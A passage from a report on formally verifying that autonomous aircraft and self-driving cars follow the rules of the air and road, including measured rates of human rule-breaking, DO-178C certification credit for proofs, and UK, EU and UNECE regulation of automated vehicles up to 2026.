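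That formula is too strict, because it would be false even for a perfect manoeuvre. "Merging" is true only at the moment when the car starts to move back, but once the car has passed a slower vehicle, it normally remains safe to return, so the two statements would differ one step later. The path satisfies the weaker rule □(merging ⇒ safeToReturn), but so would a car that stayed in the fast lane forever. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest using a logic with time limits, which would allow the car a few seconds to return. Somebody then has to choose the time limit, as with the rule that an aircraft must leave the runway "as soon as it is possible".

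British overtaking rules raise similar problems. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) turns Highway Code rules into assertions, which are statements that a program can test during a drive. Interpreting the advice to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" required a model of a complete overtaking manoeuvre. If overtaking takes eight seconds and both the car and an oncoming vehicle travel at 25 m/s, they cover a combined 400 metres, so the oncoming vehicle has to start further away than that.

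### How often human drivers break the rules

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues combined German traffic law, the Vienna Convention and court decisions. They rewrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, then translated it into metric temporal logic. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated traffic rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic and tested their formulas on recorded traffic.

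The motorway study tested its formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 22.1% |
| Don't brake abruptly without a reason | 5.1% |
| Don't pass on the right | 0.8% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.2% |
| At least one of these | 63.4% |

No vehicle broke the rules on stopping, reversing or leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, but the situations those rules cover didn't occur.

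The individual percentages add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 1.8% broke more than one. Perhaps the drivers who broke the speed limit mostly had a clear road, while those who followed too closely were stuck behind slower traffic. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so the share of drivers who break a rule during a whole journey is probably higher.

A driver can violate the formula without driving badly. When a driver at 35 m/s approaches a car travelling at 25 m/s, the formula requires a gap of 42 metres. Few police officers would object if the driver moved out to overtake when the gap was 35 metres, but the formula would already have been false for a moment.

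The braking figure also needs care, because the printed definition of unnecessary braking contains an error. It says that a car brakes unnecessarily if "the car is slowing down" *implies* that certain conditions hold. This implication is true whenever the car isn't slowing down, so a car travelling at constant speed would count as braking unnecessarily. The "implies" should be an "and". The researchers must have used a different version in their program, since about 95% of the vehicles passed.

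These results make both obvious standards for an autonomous car unattractive. If a regulator asked only that the car obey the rules as often as people do, it could follow too closely in more than a third of such recordings. Allowing no violations would require the car to do something that most of these drivers didn't manage for several seconds.

Maierhofer and colleagues favour strict obedience, and argue that it needn't disrupt traffic because autonomous cars react faster. The formula supports them on following distance. At 30 m/s behind a car at the same speed, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds requires a gap of 11 metres, whereas a reaction time of one second requires 32. Faster reactions don't help with speed limits, but a car driving exactly at the limit can't break their rule on holding up traffic, because that rule allows speeds almost 15 m/s below the limit. That allowance is generous,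 since the Google car that police stopped for driving at 25 mph in a 35 mph zone was less than 5 m/s below its limit.

### Three seconds at the stop line

The junction study by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff used recordings from two German junctions. Their formula for a stop sign is, in shortened form:

□((passLine ∧ stopSign ∧ ¬trafficLight) ⇒ O □[0,3](atLine ∧ standstill))

A car that passes the line must at some earlier time have stayed within a metre of it for three seconds, moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. Unlike the Highway Code formula for the same kind of sign, this formula requires the car to stop. But its "once" operator has no time limit, so a proper stop at an earlier junction could excuse the car from stopping at the next one. The researchers avoid this by assuming that each recording contains only one junction.

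About 90% of the vehicles satisfied the formula, but most of them did so vacuously because they never passed a stop sign. If a quarter of the vehicles had passed one, for example, the 10% that failed would be 40% of that group. Violators typically rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just after it. In the same study, about 18% of vehicles broke the rule on traffic lights, but those vehicles were simulated, so the figure isn't evidence about people.

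Junction rules matter more for safety than the well-studied rule on following distance. According to Maierhofer and colleagues, mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, manoeuvres such as turning, reversing and joining traffic caused 18.9%, and following too closely caused 16.1%. But their formulas leave out pedestrians and cyclists and assume the car has a clear view of the junction.

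### "Well clear" in the air

American rules tell pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them. Pilots judge this by eye, but an unmanned aircraft needs numbers. NASA researchers therefore gave "well clear" a mathematical definition. With the values that the American standard uses for larger unmanned aircraft en route, two aircraft are no longer well clear if their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet and one of these conditions holds:

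- They are within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- On their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, and the "modified tau" is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau estimates how soon the aircraft will come close. For a horizontal distance r, a closing speed s and a threshold D of 4,000 feet, it is (r² − D²)/(r × s). Unlike a simple time to collision, it reaches zero when the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart.

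The head-on encounter in Webster and colleagues' 500-feet experiment shows how much stricter the American definition of well clear is. When the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart and closing at 540 feet per second, modified tau is 35.6 seconds. The aircraft would stop being well clear at about 19,700 feet, half a second after the sensor reported the intruder and long before it could complete the 13-second avoidance turn. The closest approach in the simulator was 820 feet, so the path obeys the 500-feet rule but fails the American definition by a wide margin.

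NASA's DAIDALUS software uses this definition to detect conflicts and to calculate which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to one. NASA researchers used the proof assistant PVS to prove its core algorithms correct. The proofs assume that positions and velocities are accurate and that the intruder continues in a straight line at constant speed. If the intruder turns, the software has to recalculate.

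A related NASA project extended the proof further into the software. As Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff describe it, Goodloe and colleagues proved in PVS that an abstract checker correctly determines whether two aircraft keep a minimum separation. They then wrote the checker in C and proved that the C version was faithful to the abstract one.

The agent studies prove only that the agent eventually reacts to an alert, while the DAIDALUS proofs cover only the distance at which the alert comes. An aircraft that used both would still need a proven limit on the agent's response time, as in the 500-foot experiment.

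### Repairing a path and scoring it

A planner can use the same formulas before the vehicle moves. It proposes a path, predicts where other road users will be, and finds the first moment when the path would break a rule. It then keeps the path up to that moment and replaces the rest.

Suppose a car plans to continue at 30 m/s, and the car 60 metres ahead is travelling at 25 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 metres per second, so it falls below the safe distance of 24.2 metres after about 7.2 seconds. The planner can keep the first seven seconds of the plan and then brake at 2 m/s². This keeps the gap safe because the safe distance shrinks faster than the gap does, and it satisfies the motorway study's rule against abrupt braking.

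Sometimes no available path obeys every rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes planners that then relax lower-priority rules, much as a rulebook does. It also notes that temporal logic can measure how well a path complies, a quantity called robustness. If the safe distance is 24.2 metres, a gap of 20 metres scores −4.2 and a gap of 5 metres scores −19.2. Both are violations, but the second is more dangerous, so a planner that can't avoid a violation should choose the first.

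Benchmarks for driving software need to combine such violations into one score, and the choice of weights can hide them. The original CARLA Leaderboard, which tested driving systems in a simulator, multiplied the share of the route completed by 0.7 for each red light a car ran and by 0.8 for each stop sign it ignored. A car that finished its route but ran one red light scored 70%, the same as a car that obeyed every rule and completed 70% of the route. Such a score can rank driving systems, but a regulator would also need the number of violations of each rule.

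### Blind spots

A vehicle's path can comply with the rules by luck. A car that can't recognise pedestrians may still drive perfectly in every recording without them. AJPF would easily find a missing plan for pedestrians if the environment model included them. But if the plan existed and the camera failed to detect dark clothing, a recording would be more likely to reveal the fault than a proof about beliefs.

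The check also depends on the sensors that record the movement. Drones filmed the German traffic from above, so their measurements didn't depend on any car's sensors. A monitor on board normally shares the planner's sensors, so it can't report a violation involving a van that those sensors miss. Checks of planned paths can also be wrong because other road users may not move as predicted.

Checking every path before the vehicle follows it would remove the need to generalise from a sample. If the vehicle only followed paths that passed, and the sensor data and predictions were right, all its movements would comply, even if the planner was too complicated to verify. But the vehicle must always have a compliant path to fall back on. Emergency braking is an obvious choice, since a safe following distance ensures that the car can stop without hitting the vehicle ahead, but stopping on a clear German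 motorway is against the rules.

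## What aviation regulators require and how they have treated this evidence

An aircraft needs more than compliance with the Rules of the Air to be approved. Aviation regulators certify its design, license its pilot, and authorise particular kinds of flight. In each case they also decide how much credit to give a piece of evidence, meaning how much other work the applicant can leave out because of it. A proof about an agent could contribute to each of these decisions in a different way.

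### Aircraft, pilots and operations

A large civil aircraft receives a type certificate if its design meets the airworthiness code. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, call such an aircraft "safe to fly". Whether it is also "flown safely" depends on the pilot and on the operating rules, which include the Rules of the Air. Both questions apply to software that replaces the pilot, because it is part of the aircraft's equipment and also decides how the aircraft flies.

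Paragraph 1301 of the European airworthiness code requires installed equipment to suit its intended function and to work properly. A proof that the agent never taxis without clearance helps show that it meets this requirement, if the manufacturer has listed that behaviour among the agent's functions.

Regulators issue pilot's licences only to people, who must pass exams and fly with an examiner. A proof that a program follows the Rules of the Air could cover some of what the air law exam covers, and more thoroughly, because an exam only samples what a candidate knows.

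Regulators can also reduce risk by restricting where and when an aircraft flies. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced rules that let people fly small unmanned aircraft in daylight and twilight, within sight and in confined areas. In Britain and the European Union, an operator who wants to exceed the standard limits for drones submits a risk assessment of the planned flights. A proof about an agent may be easiest to use under such restrictions, because they can help to make the proof's assumptions true. For example, if every aircraft in the permitted airspace has to broadcast its position, it is more reasonable to assume that the agent will learn about every intruder.

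Fisher and colleagues stressed in their 2018 paper on self-certifying systems that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A regulator certifies an aircraft when it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can therefore refuse an aircraft whose agent has passed every check, or certify one whose software nobody has model checked.

### Failure rates and wrong decisions

Paragraph 1309 of the same code deals with failures. Patchett and colleagues give these limits:

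| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

These limits are better suited to parts that wear out than to programs. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the record of similar pumps, but VEC123's leftover fuel level was a fault that occurred every time the aircraft followed the faulty plan. Testing can't show that a program meets the strictest limit, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years.

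A proof doesn't give a failure rate, because accidents can still happen when its assumptions are false. Suppose the sensor misses a dangerous intruder once in 10,000 flight hours, and half of the missed intruders lead to a collision. Collisions will then happen at least once per 20,000 flight hours, however good the agent is. That rate is 50,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

Before estimating rates, engineers ask whether a system could perform each of its functions when it shouldn't, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it incorrectly. The same questions can reveal gaps in a set of properties. Webster and colleagues' 2014 formula for intruders requires the agent to enter its emergency-avoid phase if it believes there is an intruder, so it covers a failure to act. But an agent that takes evasive action in an empty sky also satisfies the formula, which leaves the quality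 of the manoeuvre to the Planner.

Designers often reduce the effect of failures by installing several versions of a function, built differently and kept physically apart. Two copies of one agent wouldn't provide this protection because they would make the same wrong decision. Agents built by two teams might provide it, unless both teams had checked their programs against the same mistaken formula.

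Patchett and colleagues also question how well paragraph 1309 fits unmanned aircraft. The paragraph's main purpose is to keep passenger aircraft in the air or land them safely, whereas a designer might want an unmanned aircraft to crash deliberately in an empty field, where it would hurt nobody.

### What DO-178C lets a proof replace

Because nobody can measure such low failure rates in software, regulators look at how its developers worked. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA published in December 2011. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect an error could have, with A for catastrophic effects. Level A has 71 objectives. Developers have to write the requirements, trace the code to them, review both, and test the program thoroughly enough to exercise its whole structure. An agent that could steer an aircraft into an airliner would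 presumably need level A, unless another system could prevent the collision.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from the same month, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of these objectives. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption.

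Under these conditions, a proof can replace some of the reviews that compare requirements, design and code, and some of the tests that compare the program with its requirements. Developers who replace tests this way no longer have to measure how much of the code those tests exercised, but they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer. Airbus has already used proofs in place of some unit tests for A380 software.

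An AJPF result would probably earn less credit than such a proof. If the aircraft ran the agent the way AJPF does, Gwendolen's interpreter and the Java virtual machine would also be airborne software and have to meet the objectives for the agent's level. Both are much larger than an agent of a few dozen plans. Compiling the agent would avoid this, but the developers would then have to show that the compiled code matched the version they had checked.

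The 23 properties also do not describe everything VEC123 should do, so the developers would have to test the rest in the usual way. The assumptions would be a bigger problem, because no manufacturer could show that a real aircraft's sensors are always accurate.

### Qualifying the model checker

Developers who rely on a tool's results without checking them have to show that the tool is reliable. Webster and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that AJPF would need rigorous tool qualification before a regulator could accept its results.

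DO-330, another companion to DO-178C, sets the requirements, which depend on how much harm a faulty tool could do. They are lighter for a model checker, which can only miss an existing error, than for a program that generates code, which can introduce one into the aircraft. DO-330's levels run from 1 (the strictest) to 5. AJPF would normally need level 5, but it would need level 4 if the developers of level A or B software also used its results to justify dropping a check that AJPF doesn't perform itself.

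To qualify a tool at level 5, developers write down what it has to do in their project and test whether it does so in the setting where they will use it. For AJPF, they could write faulty agents, which it must reject, and correct ones, which it must pass. The faulty agents could include one with the planted mistake from 2011. Qualification covers a particular version of the tool for a particular use, so developers might have to repeat some of the work after updating AJPF.

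The most worrying errors would make AJPF skip part of the search. If it treated a new state as one it had already visited, it would not search anything that could follow from that state and might pass a faulty agent. Developers could compare the result with SPIN's, using the model that AJPF can export, but the same error could affect both results because AJPF generates that model.

### The reception of the aircraft studies

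Webster and colleagues wrote that their evidence "could be presented" to a regulator such as the FAA or the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), but they do not report that anyone presented it. Neither their paper nor the 2015 overview by Patchett and colleagues mentions a regulator accepting or rejecting a proof of this kind. Regulators may have given unpublished opinions, so it is unknown how much credit, if any, a regulator would have given such a proof.

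Patchett and colleagues describe how such a proof might fit into a larger process called virtual certification. Engineers first formally verify the decision layer. They then connect it to a simple model of the aircraft and test it across a wide range of weather, traffic and sensor performance, measuring how well it follows the Rules of the Air. They use more detailed models to refine the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and real-time simulations to demonstrate the main results to regulators.

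ASTRAEA, a British programme that aimed to let unmanned aircraft use all classes of airspace, was developing its own virtual certification process. It started from the airworthiness code for light aircraft and planned to document special conditions for matters the code didn't cover, including levels of autonomy and emergency recovery.

Patchett and colleagues doubted that regulators would ever certify an unmanned aircraft on virtual evidence. They expected it to help test teams concentrate their flights on uncertain or risky conditions instead of easy ones. Two of the three, Jump and Fisher, had worked on the 2014 study and supported the method.

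They also saw an advantage over the testing of manned aircraft. Test pilots are highly trained, and the pilots who later fly the aircraft may make different decisions. With software, every aircraft can run the program that engineers verified, although any mistake they missed will also be on every aircraft.

International policy was another obstacle because it still required a pilot. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, called a remote pilot essential for unmanned aircraft that fly near other civil aircraft, and it did not expect fully autonomous operation in the foreseeable future. As long as a human remained responsible for the whole flight, regulators had less need to decide how much weight to give a proof about the software.

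### Reactions, rules and principles

In their 2020 framework for certification, Fisher and colleagues considered what regulators would have to change. They proposed dividing an autonomous system into three layers, according to the kind of behaviour each produces:

- The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading.
- The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air.
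- The principles layer deals with unusual situations in which no rule applies or the system may need to break one. In aviation, its principles would come from airmanship.

The rules and principles layers are both part of the decision layer. Suppose an intruder keeps approaching after the aircraft has turned right. The rules layer chose the turn and the reactions layer flew it, but the principles layer has to decide whether to turn left now.

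This division could help answer the objection that programmers rewrite properties to suit their programs. A regulator could require the rules layer to satisfy the original head-on formula without exceptions, and then examine separately when the principles layer may overrule it. Someone would have to verify both layers and the condition for switching between them. The aircraft may follow a rule into a collision if the principles layer intervenes too late, but if it intervenes too readily, the proof about the rules layer will cover little of how the aircraft flies.

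Fisher and colleagues argue that existing standards are unsuitable for this work because they were written for people and leave out prohibitions that seem obvious. Nobody needs to tell a human air traffic controller not to direct two aircraft into each other, but a software specification should include that rule.

They also want regulators to specify how busy a system must be, because an automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict by keeping all aircraft on the ground. A regulator could rule this out by setting a minimum level of traffic or a maximum wait for permission to take off. The aircraft formulas have the same weakness, since an agent can satisfy the rule against taxiing without clearance by never leaving the ramp.

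Certification also usually assumes that engineers can list all of a system's hazards in advance and that the list won't change during the system's life. This assumption is doubtful for an aircraft that meets unfamiliar situations, and more doubtful if its software continues to learn. Model checking doesn't remove the problem, because an environment model is also a list of what people expected the agent to meet.

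### Examining software like a pilot

Fisher and colleagues also suggest deriving requirements from the way regulators license people. They start with the abilities that a licence tests, and then ask how to assess each one in software:

| What a pilot needs | How to assess it in software |
| --- | --- |
| Physical skill, such as making the fine adjustments for a landing | Simulation, and tests of the component skills |
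| Knowledge of flying, such as how to use notices about hazards | Scenarios that require the knowledge, or formal verification |
| Knowledge of the rules | Scenarios or formal verification |
| A sense of which rules matter most | Verification of explicit priorities, or scenarios with ethical conflicts |

Software could store all the answers to a written exam without being able to use them, so the table lists required behaviour instead. The last row applies when, for example, an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by entering forbidden airspace over empty land. Its remote pilot should tell air traffic control and enter the forbidden airspace. Verification could prove that an agent with explicit priorities would make the same choice, given accurate information about the ground below.

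It is harder to list the abilities that examiners never test because they take them for granted. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, notices when an engine sounds wrong, and doesn't want to die in a crash. Software lacks these qualities unless someone builds them in. But regulators don't need to worry that an agent will be too proud to accept criticism of its flying.

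The comparison with pilots is a good way to find missing requirements, but it shouldn't determine how much testing is enough. An examiner can learn a lot from one flight because people who handle a few situations well usually handle similar ones well too. But a program may handle 99 situations correctly and fail in the next because of one missing line of code.

### The rules that replaced the 2007 Regulations

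A manufacturer who wanted to use the 2011 or 2014 proofs today would have to update them, because the Rules of the Air Regulations 2007 no longer apply. The Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA) took effect in the UK in December 2014. The UK kept them in its own law after leaving the European Union, and the Rules of the Air Regulations 2015 add national provisions.

Aircraft that meet head-on must still turn right if there is a danger of collision, so that formula needs little change. The aerodrome rule now requires left turns only when an aircraft approaches to land and after it takes off, unless a signal or a controller indicates otherwise. The old formula covered every turn near an aerodrome, so it is stricter than necessary.

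The 500-feet rule has changed more. SERA generally requires flights under visual rules away from built-up areas to stay at least 500 feet above the ground or nearby obstacles. However, the CAA has permitted lower flights that keep 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures. The experiment with VEC123 measured only horizontal separation from another aircraft, so it can't show that an aircraft obeys the height rule.

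SERA also allows the pilot in command to depart from the rules when this is absolutely necessary for safety, which provides a legal basis for turning left to avoid an aircraft that is turning the wrong way. But an agent that turns left whenever it believes the other pilot intends to turn left might not meet the demanding test of "absolutely necessary". The provision also refers to a pilot, so if a remote pilot is in command while the agent makes the decision, somebody has to establish whose judgement of necessity counts.

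### Learned functions and flight without a pilot in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which are not yet in force. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems, and should create a framework that can later cover other uses in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA still had to respond to comments on this first proposal, and that a second would contain requirements for particular areas of aviation.

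EASA also publishes guidance in a concept paper. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the second issue to March 2024 and lists a wider technical scope and advanced automation among the next steps. Ryan explains that the proposed third issue, on which EASA invited comments until 12 August 2026, covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and "Level 3" advanced automation. A BDI agent is a symbolic program, so this guidance may apply to handwritten decision layers as well as learned ones. It could give manufacturers a more specific place to use a proof about an agent than DO-178C does, but that depends on the final text.

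SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing a separate standard for machine learning with EUROCAE, a European organisation that sets standards for aviation equipment. They need one because DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can trace the individual numbers inside a neural network in this way. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed the existing standards to explain why engineers can't rely on them for AI.

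The new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming to publish in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's official page, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The group plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so manufacturers that train a decision layer this way will have to wait longer for specific guidance.

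The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. It favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Under the proposal, people could supervise largely automated flights without a pilot's licence, and manufacturers would declare that their aircraft met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. This would move much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the operating company and the manufacturer.

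In Britain, the CAA set out general principles for AI and autonomy in 2024, including safety, transparency and accountability. An agent that records the reasons for its choices fits the principle of transparency well. But the principles don't specify what evidence would show that an agent follows the rules of the air, or whether a model checker's result could replace any tests.

Smaller drones may give regulators an earlier chance to consider such evidence. In July 2026, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) invited comments on a software standard for EASA's "Specific" category, in which operators need approval for flights beyond the basic limits. The draft sets minimum development processes and limits on verification without prescribing detailed methods. If the final version keeps that approach, a drone maker could propose model checking for a small decision layer and restrict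 the drone's flights to conditions that match the environment model.

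## What road regulators require of a vehicle that must obey traffic law

Road authorities, like aviation authorities, have traditionally approved the vehicle and licensed its driver separately. A car's type approval covers features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether the car stops at red lights, because that has been the driver's job. When software drives, regulators have to decide what counts as lawful driving and what evidence of it they will accept.

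### Obedience, care and harm

Regulators have used three standards: the vehicle must obey every traffic rule, drive as a careful and competent human would, or cause no more harm than human drivers do. A vehicle can meet one standard and fail another. A car that swerves over a solid white line to avoid a child breaks a rule, but a careful driver would do the same. A car that rolls slowly through stop signs when nobody is near may never hurt anyone, but it breaks the law every time. A car that passes a crowded playground at the speed limit may obey the rules while driving carelessly.

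| Standard | Where it appears | Evidence it calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey every traffic rule | German law on autonomous vehicles, traffic law in US states | a check of each rule, and records of violations |
| Drive like a careful and competent human | the United Kingdom, the new United Nations regulation | tests in many situations, and somebody to judge the driving |
| Cause no more harm than human drivers | an indicative figure in European Union law, the UK's yearly review of the whole fleet | crash statistics over very long distances |

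Most jurisdictions combine them. The UK, for example, uses all three at different points.

### Britain's argument about a digital highway code

Researchers have built prototypes of a digital highway code for a few junction rules, but the UK government has not issued an official one. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered the idea in a review that began in 2018.

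According to Out-Law News, FiveAI, a British developer of self-driving software, wanted a road code for self-driving cars to say when they may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, when they may mount the pavement, and what they should do if the traffic lights fail. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), an analysis by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission of 178 responses to their first consultation, records that FiveAI also suggested air traffic control as an example. The company thought regulators there had helped developers by writing rules as close to formal specifications as possible. A footnote in the analysis cites a formal verification of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

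People must answer FiveAI's questions before anyone can encode the answers, because a logic that handles exceptions could represent any of them but provides no way to choose between them. The consultation found little agreement. Of the 124 respondents who discussed mounting the pavement, 56% would allow it to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. The 123 who discussed speeding split roughly in half over whether an automated vehicle should ever exceed the limit. When the motoring organisation RAC polled 2,201 motorists, 85% supported speeding in the interests of safety and 68% to maintain traffic flow.

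Other respondents disagreed about whether automated vehicles should have their own rules. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted one set of rules for everybody, because two sets could confuse road users. The law firm Mills & Reeve objected to making automated vehicles imitate human drivers, comparing it to designing the first cars to behave like horses.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission rejected an "all-encompassing" digital rule book in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). They argued that nobody can predict every future situation, so regulators could not fulfil a duty to write precise rules for all of them. They thought it equally unrealistic to ask developers to prescribe a vehicle's behaviour in every scenario. Mobileye disagreed and said that the state should eventually set precise rules, which could be based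 on Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.

The commissions' argument counts against a code for every situation but not against a partial one, because rules for stop signs and passing distances can be written without foreseeing everything that might happen in traffic. The commissions noted that the government was replacing guidance with numbers, such as a proposed minimum of 1.5 metres when passing cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders at lower speeds. A partial code would help anyone who model checks a decision layer, because the formula would come from the government and not from the manufacturer whose program has to satisfy it. Mobileye's proposal lacks that advantage because a developer wrote the model.

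The commissions recommended a forum rather than a code. In it, government and developers would discuss how the rules apply to automated driving. Of the 75 people and organisations who responded to this proposal, 71 agreed and none disagreed. The forum would advise on changes to road rules but have no power to make them.

### "Safely and legally"

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads without a human monitoring it. The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which is roughly anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human were driving.

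This definition makes lawful driving partly a matter of probability. Suppose a model checker proves that a car never passes a detected stop sign without stopping, but the car's cameras miss one sign in 10,000. The proof lets the regulator concentrate on the cameras, though it doesn't establish whether that miss rate is acceptably low.

A statement of safety principles will guide the government's decisions. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June 2026, contains a draft of the statement with ten principles. The first is that vehicles should obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code. Others cover hazards, bad weather, predictable behaviour, emergency services, and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design.

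The first principle combines legal duties with advice, although the Act's definition of "legally" covers only infractions. Presumably, a vehicle that ignores the Code's advice could fail only on safety. The draft does not specify how much a breach of a "should" rule counts.

The law commissions had offered three safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The draft uses the competent and careful driver. This is stricter than the average driver standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it still too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard and that inventing one would delay deployment and go beyond the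 international rules.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. The department proposes to judge a vehicle's behaviour before authorising it, then review the safety of the whole fleet every year.

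Officials are borrowing from human driving tests to judge how vehicles behave. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition of a careful and competent driver, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This approach has the same weakness as Fisher and colleagues' comparison of aircraft software with pilots, because a few good drives are weaker evidence about a program than about a person.

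The consultation names simulation, track tests and real-world tests as sources of evidence, but does not mention formal proof. The Department for Transport's companion document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises responses to the call for evidence. Of the 61 respondents who said what a manufacturer should submit, most wanted test results and a safety case (another name for an assurance case). A safety case could include a proof. But the department left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere, so the principles give an agent no credit for recording its reasons.

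When an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the person in the driving seat has not committed an offence. The regulator can instead fine the company that obtained the authorisation, order changes, or suspend the authorisation. These arrangements have not been tested in practice. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated even under an earlier 2018 Act. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

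### Formulas for motorways, safety cases for everywhere

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Its first regulation on automated driving, number 157, took effect in January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and the regulation sets numerical limits for some of these duties. For example, at 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. The formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used for German motorways gives only about 5.7 metres for two cars at that speed, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

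Under Regulation 157, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in whenever the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. Engineers can test this requirement on a track, and could check a simple model of the car against it.

Motorways have no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic, so regulators could list the important situations and set numerical requirements for them. The regulation that UNECE's forum adopted on 24 June 2026 covers fully automated driving on all kinds of road and takes a different approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's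 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure.

The general standard is that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. They must also show that their simulators are credible, record safety data on board, and report on performance after deployment. Showing that a simulator is credible resembles qualifying a software tool in aviation. A manufacturer that relied on AJPF would probably have to justify its environment model in a similar way.

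The manufacturer writes the safety case. Several respondents to the British call for evidence thought such cases needed more independent scrutiny, and compared them unfavourably with the licensing of drivers and the regulation of medicines. A proof is easier to scrutinise independently, because a regulator with the program, the formula and the environment model could run the check again. The regulator would still need its own lawyers and engineers to decide whether the formula was right.

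The Department for Transport expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027. UNECE's forum adopted a parallel version for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International lists the United States among the markets that endorsed the new rules, but manufacturers there would not have to follow them until American regulators made rules of their own.

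### The European Union and Germany

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. Traffic rules differ between member states, and the driving system must obey those of each country where it operates. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and documents, then witnesses or carries out tests on tracks and roads.

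These rules also suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. A manufacturer could not show by test driving before approval that a vehicle meets this limit, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 20 hours a day would take nearly three years to reach that total.

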